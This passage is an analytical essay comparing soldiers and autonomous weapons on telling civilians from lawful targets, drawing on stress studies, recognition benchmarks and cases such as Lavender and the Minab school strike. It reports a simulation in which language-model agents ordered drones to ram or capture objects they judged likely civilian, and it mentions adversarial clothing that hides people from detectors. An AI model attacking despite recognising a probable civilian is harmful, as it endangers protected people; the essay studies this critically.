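Heller collects several studies of how combat conditions affect soldiers. The studies support his view that soldiers often perform badly, but they measure quite different things.

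| Who took part | What they went through | Result | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty infantry | A high-stress and a low-stress shooting course | More shots under high stress, at friend and foe alike | Threshold |
| Soldiers | 49 minutes of demanding mental work | 16% more likely to shoot a target wrongly | Threshold, d′ or both |
| Army Rangers and Navy SEALs | Simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse | Worse vigilance, reactions, reasoning and memory, by more than alcohol intoxication causes | Probably d′, though the tests were general ones |
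| Experienced infantry | High anxiety | Shooting accuracy 20 to 40% lower | Marksmanship |
| Severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets | An order to shoot people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants | 59% willing to obey | Obedience |

The researchers who ran the two shooting courses attributed the extra shots to the soldiers' wish to protect themselves, which fits Arkin's first argument. The results for the Rangers and SEALs are the best reason to think a machine's endurance would help it tell protected people from lawful targets, because someone who cannot stay alert or remember where friendly troops are has lost information needed to do so. The cadets' result favors machines over soldiers only if a machine would refuse the same order.

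Anger appears mainly to lower the threshold for identifying an object as a weapon. In *Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (2010), Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno made volunteers angry and had them identify objects in briefly shown pictures. Angry volunteers mistook harmless objects for weapons more often than those in a neutral mood, but were no more likely to mistake weapons for harmless objects. Poorer eyesight or attention would normally increase both errors. Heller cites other research in which angry soldiers ignore new information and stick to their existing preferences. This could reduce d′, the ability to tell protected people from lawful targets, when later evidence shows that a suspected fighter is a farmer.

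These experiments concern honest mistakes, unlike the Army's survey of troops in Iraq, which linked anger to deliberate mistreatment.

### What training changes

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept all this and still prefer to improve the soldiers. Heller doubts that this is possible, citing reviews in which warning people about their biases and giving them feedback made little difference. He also says that telling soldiers to suppress their emotions can make the emotions stronger. But most of this research tested general advice about how to think, and practising the decision itself has worked better.

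In 2007, Correll and colleagues reported that American police officers used the same threshold for shooting Black and White targets, while members of the public used a lower one for Black targets. The officers were also better at telling armed targets from unarmed ones (they had a higher d′). Students who practised the task showed signs of using more equal thresholds. The German officers were as biased as the civilians, which suggests that police work alone does not always have this effect.

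In 2015, Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff found that people who had practised holding back responses shot fewer civilians in a simulated shooting game, though they were under no threat while playing. *Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* came closer to real conditions and reported that police cadets made better decisions in live-fire scenarios after learning where to look. If they improved because of where they looked, the training raised d′ (their ability to tell targets from non-targets), which a stricter rule about when to fire cannot do.

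Training under threat can also stop fear from impairing a skill. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, tested 27 officers against an opponent who sometimes shot back with coloured soap cartridges. At first, the officers shot less accurately when he did. After the training, those who had practised against return fire no longer lost accuracy when he shot back. This result concerns only accuracy, and better accuracy could also make officers more likely to hit someone they had wrongly chosen to shoot.

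In the best-known study in a war zone, published in *The Lancet* in 2011, Christopher Warner and colleagues evaluated ethics training for an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. The soldiers watched film clips and discussed them with their leaders about halfway through a 15-month deployment. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and a separate sample of 421 about three months after it.

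| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 59% |

These are large changes for a cheap programme, but the study had no untrained comparison group. Violence in Iraq was falling at the time, and the amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Soldiers may also have reported less misconduct because they had just learned which answers their leaders wanted. The study did not measure whether they became better at recognising civilians, but it suggests that armies can reduce abuse as well as mistakes.

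### Emotion that stops a soldier from firing

Human Rights Watch accepts that fear and anger would not sway autonomous weapons, but objects that the weapons would also lack compassion, which it calls "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". In a passage Heller quotes, the Red Cross argues more broadly that people can choose not to use force even when it would be lawful, and that these weapons remove that possibility.

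Compassion of this kind does not change d′ or the threshold, because the soldier has already recognised the person. Its counterpart is the anger that leads a soldier to hurt someone he knows is a civilian. Experiments that use pictures of men holding guns or phones cannot test the effect of either emotion.

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, describes hiding with his sniper team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of about five or six walked a slow loop around them with some goats. She kept looking at them, and they later realised she had been reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. Fighters came soon afterwards. When the team discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting a child. Scharre believes the law would have allowed them to shoot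 her because she was acting as a lookout, and that a robot built to follow the law exactly would have killed her.

The case shows a problem with scoring soldiers and machines by the law alone. Such a test would count sparing the girl as an error and killing her as correct, so a machine that killed her would score higher than soldiers who spared her.

Heller replies that compassion is an unreliable safeguard. It cannot protect a civilian whom a soldier mistakes for a fighter, because the soldier feels no need to spare him. It is also unlikely to work when someone drops a bomb from 25,000 feet or fires a rocket at a target 50 miles away. And soldiers who do see their victims have often killed them anyway. Heller cites a list of 20 places where attackers were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and concludes that a machine programmed never to attack anyone it identifies as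 a civilian would be an improvement.

The point about mistakes is correct, and it makes compassion irrelevant to much of the argument about distinction. The point about massacres is weaker. Nobody counts the killings that compassion prevents, so their number cannot be compared with the number of people killed in massacres. Many massacres also happen because commanders want them, and those commanders would have no reason to leave the protective rule in the software.

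Heller also questions whether mercy towards enemy fighters is always good. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view and frightened him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man may have gone on to kill others. Scharre's soldiers took the same kind of risk by sparing the girl, and fighters then arrived. Most people would still think the soldiers were right to spare her, so the risk alone does not show that mercy is wrong.

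Another reply is that an army could build restraint into a machine by requiring a high level of certainty before it fires. This would help protect people whose status is unclear, and the machine would apply the threshold as strictly on its hundredth mission as on its first. But the threshold would not have saved the girl if the machine had identified her as a lookout with near certainty. To spare her, it would need a separate rule against shooting children. An army could write one, since rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, but it would have to anticipate the case, whereas Scharre's team needed no written rule. The enemy could also learn the rule and send more children, though it could do the same against soldiers known to spare them.

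In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz reject the assumption that killing becomes more moral as it becomes less emotional. Some of the worst killing in history was systematic, carried out by people who treated it as a task, and Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would reproduce this. In their view, reducing people to targets in a system would encourage those who run it to value the targets' lives less, and would make those who kill feel less responsible.

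This argument is more about the officials who build the system and set its threshold than about the machine. A machine that feels no fear or anger does not help civilians if those officials have stopped caring how many civilians it flags. But detachment could also give officials time to set a careful threshold and check the results. Heller makes a similar point about people who program and activate weapons away from the fighting. Experiments on individual shooters cannot show which would happen.

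### From the laboratory to combat

Most participants in these experiments were students or police officers, and most of them faced little danger. In the experiment with the shock belt, the soldiers' average heart rate was about 90 beats per minute under threat and 83 without it. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 studies, describes a scenario with an armed attacker in which heart rates rose from about 86 to 181. Extreme fear may have effects that mild fear does not, so finding no effect from a mild shock is poor evidence about how soldiers behave in an ambush.

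Combat experience makes it even harder to predict how soldiers would behave. In *Immersion in shooting simulations following real-world combat experience*, Biggs, Ives and colleagues note that simulators cannot reproduce some of the threats in a real fight. They suggest that veterans might not take simulators seriously, or that having been in combat might help them immerse themselves. Either way, a veteran's score may differ from how he behaves in the field.

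The tasks are also narrower than the judgments the law requires. Participants usually have about a second to tell a gun from a phone, or one camouflage pattern from another. The drone crew at Uruzgan had hours, and the soldiers in Kunar had to judge what people on a ridge were doing and why. In none of the experiments do participants have to decide whether an armed man is a fighter or a shopkeeper guarding his goods. In many of them, half of the targets are armed, so participants learn to expect a gun far more often than they would in a town where one person in fifty is a fighter.

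The findings about fear and self-protection are still the most likely to apply in combat, where the danger is greater and soldiers have a real reason to fire early. They support the claim that a machine could wait for more evidence than a frightened soldier does. The support for the claim that a machine would have a higher d′ is weaker and comes mainly from findings on exhaustion and on shots fired before the shooter has looked properly. None of these studies tested a machine on the same task, so they cannot show that it would recognise a surrendering man, however long it waited.

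## Tests of machine recognition

Engineers test image-recognition software by running it on pictures that people have already labelled and counting its mistakes. They have published many such tests on military vehicles, weapons and people seen from drones. No public test measures how well a machine tells civilians from combatants as the law defines them. The published tests cover parts of that task, and most count errors in a way that rules out calculating d′ for protected people.

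### From sensor to cut-off

A weapon that finds its targets by camera identifies them in a series of steps, and a mistake at any step can lead it to kill a protected person. The table shows these steps for a soldier who has dropped his rifle and is standing beside a road with his hands up.

| Step | What the system does | How it can fail the surrendering soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The camera turns the scene into pixels | From far away he covers only a few pixels, too few to show his hands |
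| Detection | Software marks the parts of the picture that may contain a person | It marks nothing, so the weapon fires at a truck next to him as if nobody were there |
| Label | Software assigns each marked part to a class that the designers chose in advance | The list includes "soldier" but not "surrendering soldier" |
| Confidence score | Software calculates how well he matches the class | His uniform is clear, so he scores 0.97 as a soldier |
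| Cut-off | The weapon attacks anything that scores above a number people have set | Almost any cut-off would let the attack go ahead |

A stricter cut-off would not save him, because the software is right to be confident that he is a soldier.

Published tests usually report recall, the share of objects in the pictures that the software found, and precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. Many combine the two across all possible cut-offs into a score called average precision, with a maximum of 100%. These measures do not show the false-positive rate, the share of harmless people whom the software wrongly flags.

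The difference matters a great deal when few people are armed. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector for security cameras that reached 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 new images, of which only 444 contained no weapon. If each of the others showed one weapon, the detector found about 1,576 weapons and raised about 95 false alarms. If it checked one picture of each person in the hypothetical town, where only the 20 fighters carry weapons, and raised false alarms at the same rate per picture, it would find 18 fighters and wrongly flag about 43 civilians. Its precision would fall from 94% to about 30% because a much smaller share of the pictures would show weapons.

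### Finding people from the air

In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, a search-and-rescue study, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a widely used detector on thermal drone images from recordings not used to train it. It detected 54.5% of the people, with about one false alarm in every seven frames.

The software did much worse with people who kept still. Venkat and Anjali filmed someone sitting or lying in ordinary clothes from heights of 60 to 117 metres, and the person appeared among the software's 16 strongest candidates in at most 7.5% of the samples. When the same person wore a bright vest, the software at its best settings succeeded in 95% to 100% of samples at 60 and 90 metres. The footage comes from one site and does not show whether clothing, posture, height or tree cover caused most of the failures.

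A wounded soldier is likely to be lying still in drab clothes, which may make him hard to detect. A weapon that doesn't detect him can't identify him as hors de combat. It won't aim at him, but it may kill him by attacking a nearby vehicle.

Flying lower and more slowly helps drones detect people. Venkat and Anjali cite a drone that flew at about 35 metres and walking pace, combined thermal images from many positions, and found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees with only one false alert. This supports Arkin's point that a machine can move closer and look again. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) found that recall in real search missions fell as each pixel covered more ground.

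### Soldiers and civilians

Researchers have many collections of aerial images for detecting people. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) lists some that include thermal images, tiny figures in wide scenes and swimmers at sea. Collections of drone images that distinguish soldiers from civilians are much scarcer.

The military dataset KIIT-MiTA has 1,700 drone images and seven classes, including "soldier", "tank" and "vehicle", but no class for civilians. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) altered these images to imitate night vision, thermal cameras and light fog, and also made a greyscale version. Their detector found between 56% and 67% of the objects, depending on the version. Even a more accurate detector with these classes could only label a farmer as a soldier or a piece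 of equipment, or leave him unlabelled.

Other collections include civilians. Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, trained a detector on a 12-class dataset and reported an average precision of 94.3% for soldiers, 93.5% for camouflaged soldiers and 87.2% for civilians. These scores are high, but the civilian score doesn't separate civilians the software missed from civilians it mistook for soldiers, and only the latter mistake is a wrongful targeting error.

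Software trained on the dataset in Shatnawi's *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (2026) achieved an average precision of 89.6% across tanks, drones, soldiers and "people". *Military objects in military environments* (2025), an earlier version, describes the "people" class as civilians. Drone pictures of soldiers were hard to find, so Shatnawi made them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but took the pictures of civilians from existing collections of pedestrian images. The software might therefore learn to tell game graphics from photographs instead of soldiers from civilians. Shatnawi also selected civilians who looked clearly different from the soldiers, which excludes the cases where a mistake is most likely.

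At best, these tests measure whether software can recognise a uniform, which does not help it identify a fighter in jeans as a lawful target or a shopkeeper with a rifle as a protected person.

### Weapons, emblems and surrender

Guns are hard to recognise when they are small in the picture. The first model in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) had an average precision of 41% overall but only 15% for small objects. Nearly every rifle is a small object when seen from a drone at 100 metres. The model's developers also tried pictures of people holding phones and infrared thermometers, the kind of harmless objects a weapon would have to tell from guns.

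Protective emblems should be among the easiest things to recognise, because they are standard and people want them to be seen. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows ordinary detection software picking out red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This demonstrates that detection is possible but does not measure how often it would fail in smoke or at a steep angle. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most protected people wear no emblem, so a weapon would have to recognise them by their condition, such as being wounded, unarmed or about to surrender.

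High accuracy scores in gesture research can be misleading. Two researchers reported in 2021 that their software recognised ten rescue gestures in drone video with over 99% accuracy. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation*, found that all the video came from six people and that the researchers had split its frames at random between training and testing. The same people therefore appeared in both sets, and the software may have learned how those six people move. The result is weak evidence of how well the software would work on other people, and none of the gestures was a surrender. There appears to be no publicly tested error rate for recognising surrender from a drone.

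### Look-alikes

The most direct recent test of whether machines attack harmless look-alikes used objects, not people. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) simulated four drones defending an area under the command of a small commercial AI model. Each approaching object had a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian drone. The model received a still picture of each object its drones detected and decided whether to ram it, capture it or leave it alone.

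Three models played a total of 240 games. They sent a drone after a bird at most once, but went after civilian drones dozens to low hundreds of times per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in its 80 games. A single civilian drone could add to this count many times, because the models issued new orders every three or five seconds and a capture needed at least two drones. Given the game's odds, only about 25 civilian drones would be expected in those 80 games, so the count can't serve as an error rate.

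All three models would have looked almost perfect if the only harmless objects had been birds. Many tests of person recognition are similarly easy, because they compare soldiers in full kit with pedestrians on a city street. Suppose 95% of the people in a test are easy to classify and the software gets 99.9% of them right, while the other 5% are look-alikes and it gets only half of them right. Its overall accuracy would still be 97%. The girls with sickles in Kunar belong to the 5%, so a test of whether a machine would have spared them has to consist largely of such cases, with the results for them reported separately.

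The models also explained each order, and some explanations show that they attacked without mistaking the object. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that one object appeared to be a civilian drone and ordered its capture anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 noted another drone's civilian markings, expressed uncertainty, and sent a drone to ram it "to resolve the ambiguity". The problem in both cases seems to be the firing threshold rather than d′, and the decisions reverse the legal presumption that an attacker in doubt must hold fire. However, the instructions gave the models little reason for caution. They stated that most objects were hostile and that attacking a harmless one would waste a turn, but did not mention that it would hurt anyone.

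The simulation was also easier than real life because the software detected everything in its field of view and the pictures stayed equally clear at any distance. It included only three pictures of civilian drones and three of birds. One of the bird pictures never reached any model, so the excellent result on birds rests on two pictures. Telling protected people from lawful targets can also depend on facts that no picture shows.

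### Unfamiliar conditions

Recognition software can learn shortcuts that depend on the season, lighting or background of its training pictures, so it can fail on new pictures that a person would find easy. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to tell 15 types of military vehicle apart and then tested it on camouflaged ones. Most were close to the camera and clearly visible, but foliage and netting covered the details that distinguish one type from another. The detector's score fell, then partly recovered after they used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. That remedy requires knowing in advance what kind of change to expect.

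In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a ready-made model on vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine, and its results differed greatly between videos. They also trained software to recognise dog breeds and added artificial snow, rain, blur and blocked strips to the test pictures. The table compares these results with one from Venkat and Anjali, who tested their own small detector on new recordings and on recordings that also appeared in its training data.

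| Task | Measure | Better conditions | Worse conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles, plain or camouflaged | Average precision | 86.6% | 56.8%, or 69.9% after extra training |
| Vehicles in Ukraine, best or worst video | Accuracy | 88% | 45% |
| Dog breeds, clean or spoiled pictures | Accuracy | 90% | 38% |
| People in thermal images, familiar or new recordings | Recall | 32.7% | 12.3% |

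The last row suggests that some published scores are too high because the test data resemble the training data too closely. In one public version of a dataset for mountain searches, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test pictures were exact copies of training pictures. They also describe a detector that found 84% of the people in a standard test but produced no useful lead in 18,759 frames from a real search. The detector missed members of the search team and marked bushes and rocks as people.

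Soldiers get worse in poor conditions too. In the experiment with the shock belt, they shot more than twice as many friendly figures when the camouflage patterns were hard to tell apart. But a soldier moved from a desert to a snowy forest still knows what a person looks like, while an army can't assume its software will recognize people in snow until someone has tested it there. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

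### Deliberate deception

An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that specially patterned clothing hid people from detection software more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. A human guard would probably see someone in the patterned clothing easily but could miss someone in ordinary camouflage, which is designed to fool human eyes.

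Clothing like this makes software miss people, so its most obvious use is to protect fighters from attack. It also endangers civilians indirectly, because a weapon that can't detect some of the people near a target will underestimate how many an explosion would kill. A trick that made civilians look like fighters would be worse, and an enemy who wanted to discredit an army might have a reason to try one.

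The old tricks of dressing as a civilian and pretending to surrender can fool both soldiers and machines. Soldiers, however, can become suspicious for reasons nobody planned, such as a supposed farmer's boots being too new. Software could also notice the boots, but only if its training or instructions gave it some reason to treat them as important. Machines are also vulnerable to some new tricks, although an army can check whether a particular one works by trying it on its own software.

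### A cut-off that people can check beforehand

Designers can write down a machine's cut-off as a number, so inspectors can examine it before anyone uses the weapon. They can run the same 10,000 pictures through the software at several cut-offs, count both kinds of error each time, and choose a value. Nobody can do this with a soldier, who can't state his own firing threshold and may change it after a difficult week. The detector by Al-Omari and colleagues also shows how an army could treat doubtful cases differently. When a confidence score falls within a chosen range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, the system produces an explanation of what influenced the result so that a person can check it.

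An extreme cut-off can make poor software look good to an inspector who checks only one kind of error. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested software that searches for any object a user names in words. With one set of instructions, a model reached 92.6% precision on aerial pictures but found only 2.3% of the objects. A different model found more but raised many false alarms. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this, because the software has a low d′, meaning it is poor at distinguishing the objects it seeks from everything else.

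The same cut-off can also produce different error rates in different places. Venkat and Anjali set their standard detector's cut-off at one location to keep false alarms within a chosen limit. With the same cut-off at new locations, the detector raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as the limit allowed. Having a second model re-examine the 16 strongest candidates in each picture raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7% but did not reliably reduce false alarms. An inspector's approval of a cut-off in one country therefore does not establish its error rate in another, and the army would have to check it again with pictures from the new area, preferably before arming the weapon.

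### The same mistake in every copy

Soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and temperament, so they tend to make different mistakes. Copies of the same program respond identically to the same picture, unless the program includes some randomness. Suppose a local style of coat has a 1% chance of making an observer think the wearer has a rifle. If 1,000 soldiers each meet someone wearing it and judge independently, about 10 will make the mistake. If 1,000 copies of a program see the same thing, there may be a 99% chance that none makes the mistake and a 1% chance that all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the copies could wrongly attack all 1,000 people.

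The copies would see the coat from different angles and in different light, so not all of them would fail. Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either, since a whole platoon can receive the same bad briefing. But shared mistakes are likely to be a worse problem for machines, and they also weaken the safeguard of having a second machine confirm each target. A second copy given the same picture doesn't raise d′, but a different sensor or separately developed software might if it doesn't share the flaw.

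Identical copies also have an advantage, because engineers can correct a mistake in every weapon with one update, whereas an army has to train its soldiers one group at a time and then train their replacements. A single update helps only if someone finds the mistake and the correction doesn't introduce another, so each update requires new tests.

### How much testing would be enough

Even a perfect result in a small test says little about rare errors. Suppose a machine faces n surrendering people and attacks none of them. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that the test has not ruled out, with 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

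(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an error | Error rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single mistake in n trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so a machine that made one mistake in 3,000 trials could still have an error rate of about 0.16%.

The trials must also be independent. A minute of video of one man with his hands up contains well over a thousand frames but counts as roughly one trial. The gesture software's data came from six people. Even if all six had been new to the software when it was tested, and it had read every person's gestures correctly, it could still fail with up to 39% of other people.

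The number of trials needed depends on the human error rate that the machine has to beat. In the experiment with the pellet cannon, calm police officers shot about 12% of surrendering suspects. If a machine faced the same scenes and spared 25 suspects in a row, its error rate would probably be below that figure. Showing that a machine does better than soldiers who make one such mistake in 1,000 would take at least 3,000 trials. So a machine's advantage is easiest to prove in situations where people often make mistakes, as long as both face the same situations.

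Testing under varied conditions requires many more trials. Five kinds of weather, four distances and three styles of clothing make 60 combinations, or 180,000 trials at 3,000 each. Alblas and colleagues note that nobody can test every possible picture, and they tried using AI to sort test pictures into groups that reveal where the software fails. This worked fairly well with pictures of dogs, where it found a group of blurred, cluttered pictures on which the software was only 71% accurate. With the military videos, it mostly grouped pictures by the video they came from. Human Rights Watch concludes that tests of military AI show only part of how it performs, and that armies are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them.

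Giving the weapon a narrower job reduces the number of combinations. Kate Conroy, a researcher who spoke at a Red Cross conference, argued that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, citing naval close-in guns as an example. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), she also called for tests that include factors that matter under the law of war, which the public datasets mostly leave out.

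For a weapon that attacks people, such a test would need actors who surrender, lie wounded, carry tools or guard a shop with a rifle, and others playing people who fake these things. The actors and places should be new to the software, and the testers should fix its cut-off in advance. Soldiers would judge the same scenes with the same sensors and local information, so that testers could calculate d′ and c for both the soldiers and the software. A separate team would try to fool both. Armies may have run tests like this in secret, but no results are public. Even in a very large test, actors who know that nobody will shoot them may not surrender the way frightened people do, and this weakness would be hard to remove.

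## What weapons and targeting systems have done in war

Evidence from war reflects the smoke, fear and deception that tests of recognition software mostly leave out. But nobody labels people on a battlefield in advance as protected people or lawful targets, and outsiders usually learn what a system did from someone with a stake in how its performance is judged. The recent cases also differ in how targets were chosen. Near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia, both in Ukraine, weapons reportedly selected targets themselves. In Gaza and Iran, decision-support systems reportedly proposed targets and people approved the strikes, so someone had a chance to stop each mistake.

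### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine sent fully autonomous drones into battle in 2024, set to destroy anything in a given area, according to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine about the test. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no radio or video link, so nobody could watch them. Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

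Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that soldiers died this way, as UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out. As a drone maker, he may benefit from claims that autonomous drones work. On the other hand, he was describing something Ukraine's defence ministry doesn't allow. Its rules currently forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage.

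"Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. If that is literally true, the drones did not distinguish between people at all, and their d′ was zero. Only the people who chose the area made any distinction, presumably by picking one where they believed there were only Russian soldiers. They may have been right that no civilians were there, but they couldn't know whether a soldier would be lying wounded or holding up his hands when a drone arrived, and the later flight couldn't show whether one had been.

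The lack of reported civilian deaths is not evidence that the drones could tell civilians from lawful targets. Even if each of the ten drones had met one civilian and spared him, an error rate of up to 26% would still be possible. If no civilians were there, the drones had no chance to attack one by mistake.

One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown armies that they fight better with humans in control. This is a guess, because armies drop experiments for many reasons. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian officials have been discussing looser rules with defence companies.

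### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators had directed the drone to the petrol station and left the choice of final target to software they had reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

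Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out several findings by Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators that support calling the drone autonomous.

| What investigators found | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | Whether the drone chose its target, since one flying to fixed coordinates would be just as silent |
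| Pictures of the terrain in the onboard computer | The drone could find its own way | How it chose a target on arrival |
| Code showing which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack | The designers meant the software to pick targets | Whether it had picked one before it hit the wall |
| A small Nvidia computer, which the company identified from photographs | The drone could run recognition software | Whether the fatal drone was identical, because the newspaper's article does not show its wreckage |

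The code is the most important of these findings, because the others would also fit a drone with only autonomous navigation. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. The investigators work for one side of the war, but the reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones themselves.

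The software apparently did not mistake anyone for a lawful target, so the deaths do not fit the definition of a wrongful targeting error used so far. The drone was searching for a propane tank and flew into a building. If it had flown perfectly, it might have blown up the propane and killed more people. A petrol station in a city is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, so the operators may have violated the principle of distinction before the software selected a target. Recognising propane tanks more accurately would not have made the attack lawful or the people nearby any safer.

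In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which makes it hard to say who intended the deaths. He also argues that when a drone flies without a link to its operator, nobody can verify afterwards what it saw or targeted. The Zaporizhzhia investigation is a partial counterexample, because the Russians had not encrypted the computer and experts could read what the software was supposed to find. But a list of possible targets does not show what the camera saw in the last few seconds. An army could fit its drones with recorders, although the explosion might destroy the recorders too.

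### Lavender

The best-known reports about a decision-support system concern Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved the system for wide use after officers checked a sample of several hundred people and judged about 90% of its identifications correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

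The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says analysts must examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check either account against the system.

If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked, or 10%, were not militants. The false-positive rate is a different measure, the share of all non-militants who were wrongly marked. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million residents, so that rate would be about 0.17%. The officers did not say how many militants Lavender missed, so nobody can calculate its d′.

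The figure also depends on what the officers who checked the sample counted as correct. One of Abraham's sources said that the people who trained the system applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including civil-defence workers, whom the law protects. If the officers used the term as loosely, some of the 90% were civilians. The sources also said that the number of people listed as targets depended on how high a score the army required.

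Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. A 20-second check of the target's sex catches few of these mistakes. It would spare a woman who had been given such a phone, but not a man. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators almost always face pressure to defer to an AI system's speed and authority, and he considers human control an illusion for that reason. That is a fair description of a reviewer who has 20 seconds and only the system's own file, but it is too strong as a general claim, because a reviewer with time and separate information can reject a bad target.

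### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The American forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software.

The places hit on the first day included an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission put it at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an earlier count of at least 168.

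The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base's compound. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that a wall separated the two by 2016. Images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to a Chinese summary of American press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by EconoTimes.

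The Pentagon had not published the findings of its own investigation by late November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. They describe outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Responsibility for the outdated record is in dispute. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the operation, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Both statements could be true, which would help explain why the error was missed, because staff who believe that software is checking the data have less reason to check it themselves.

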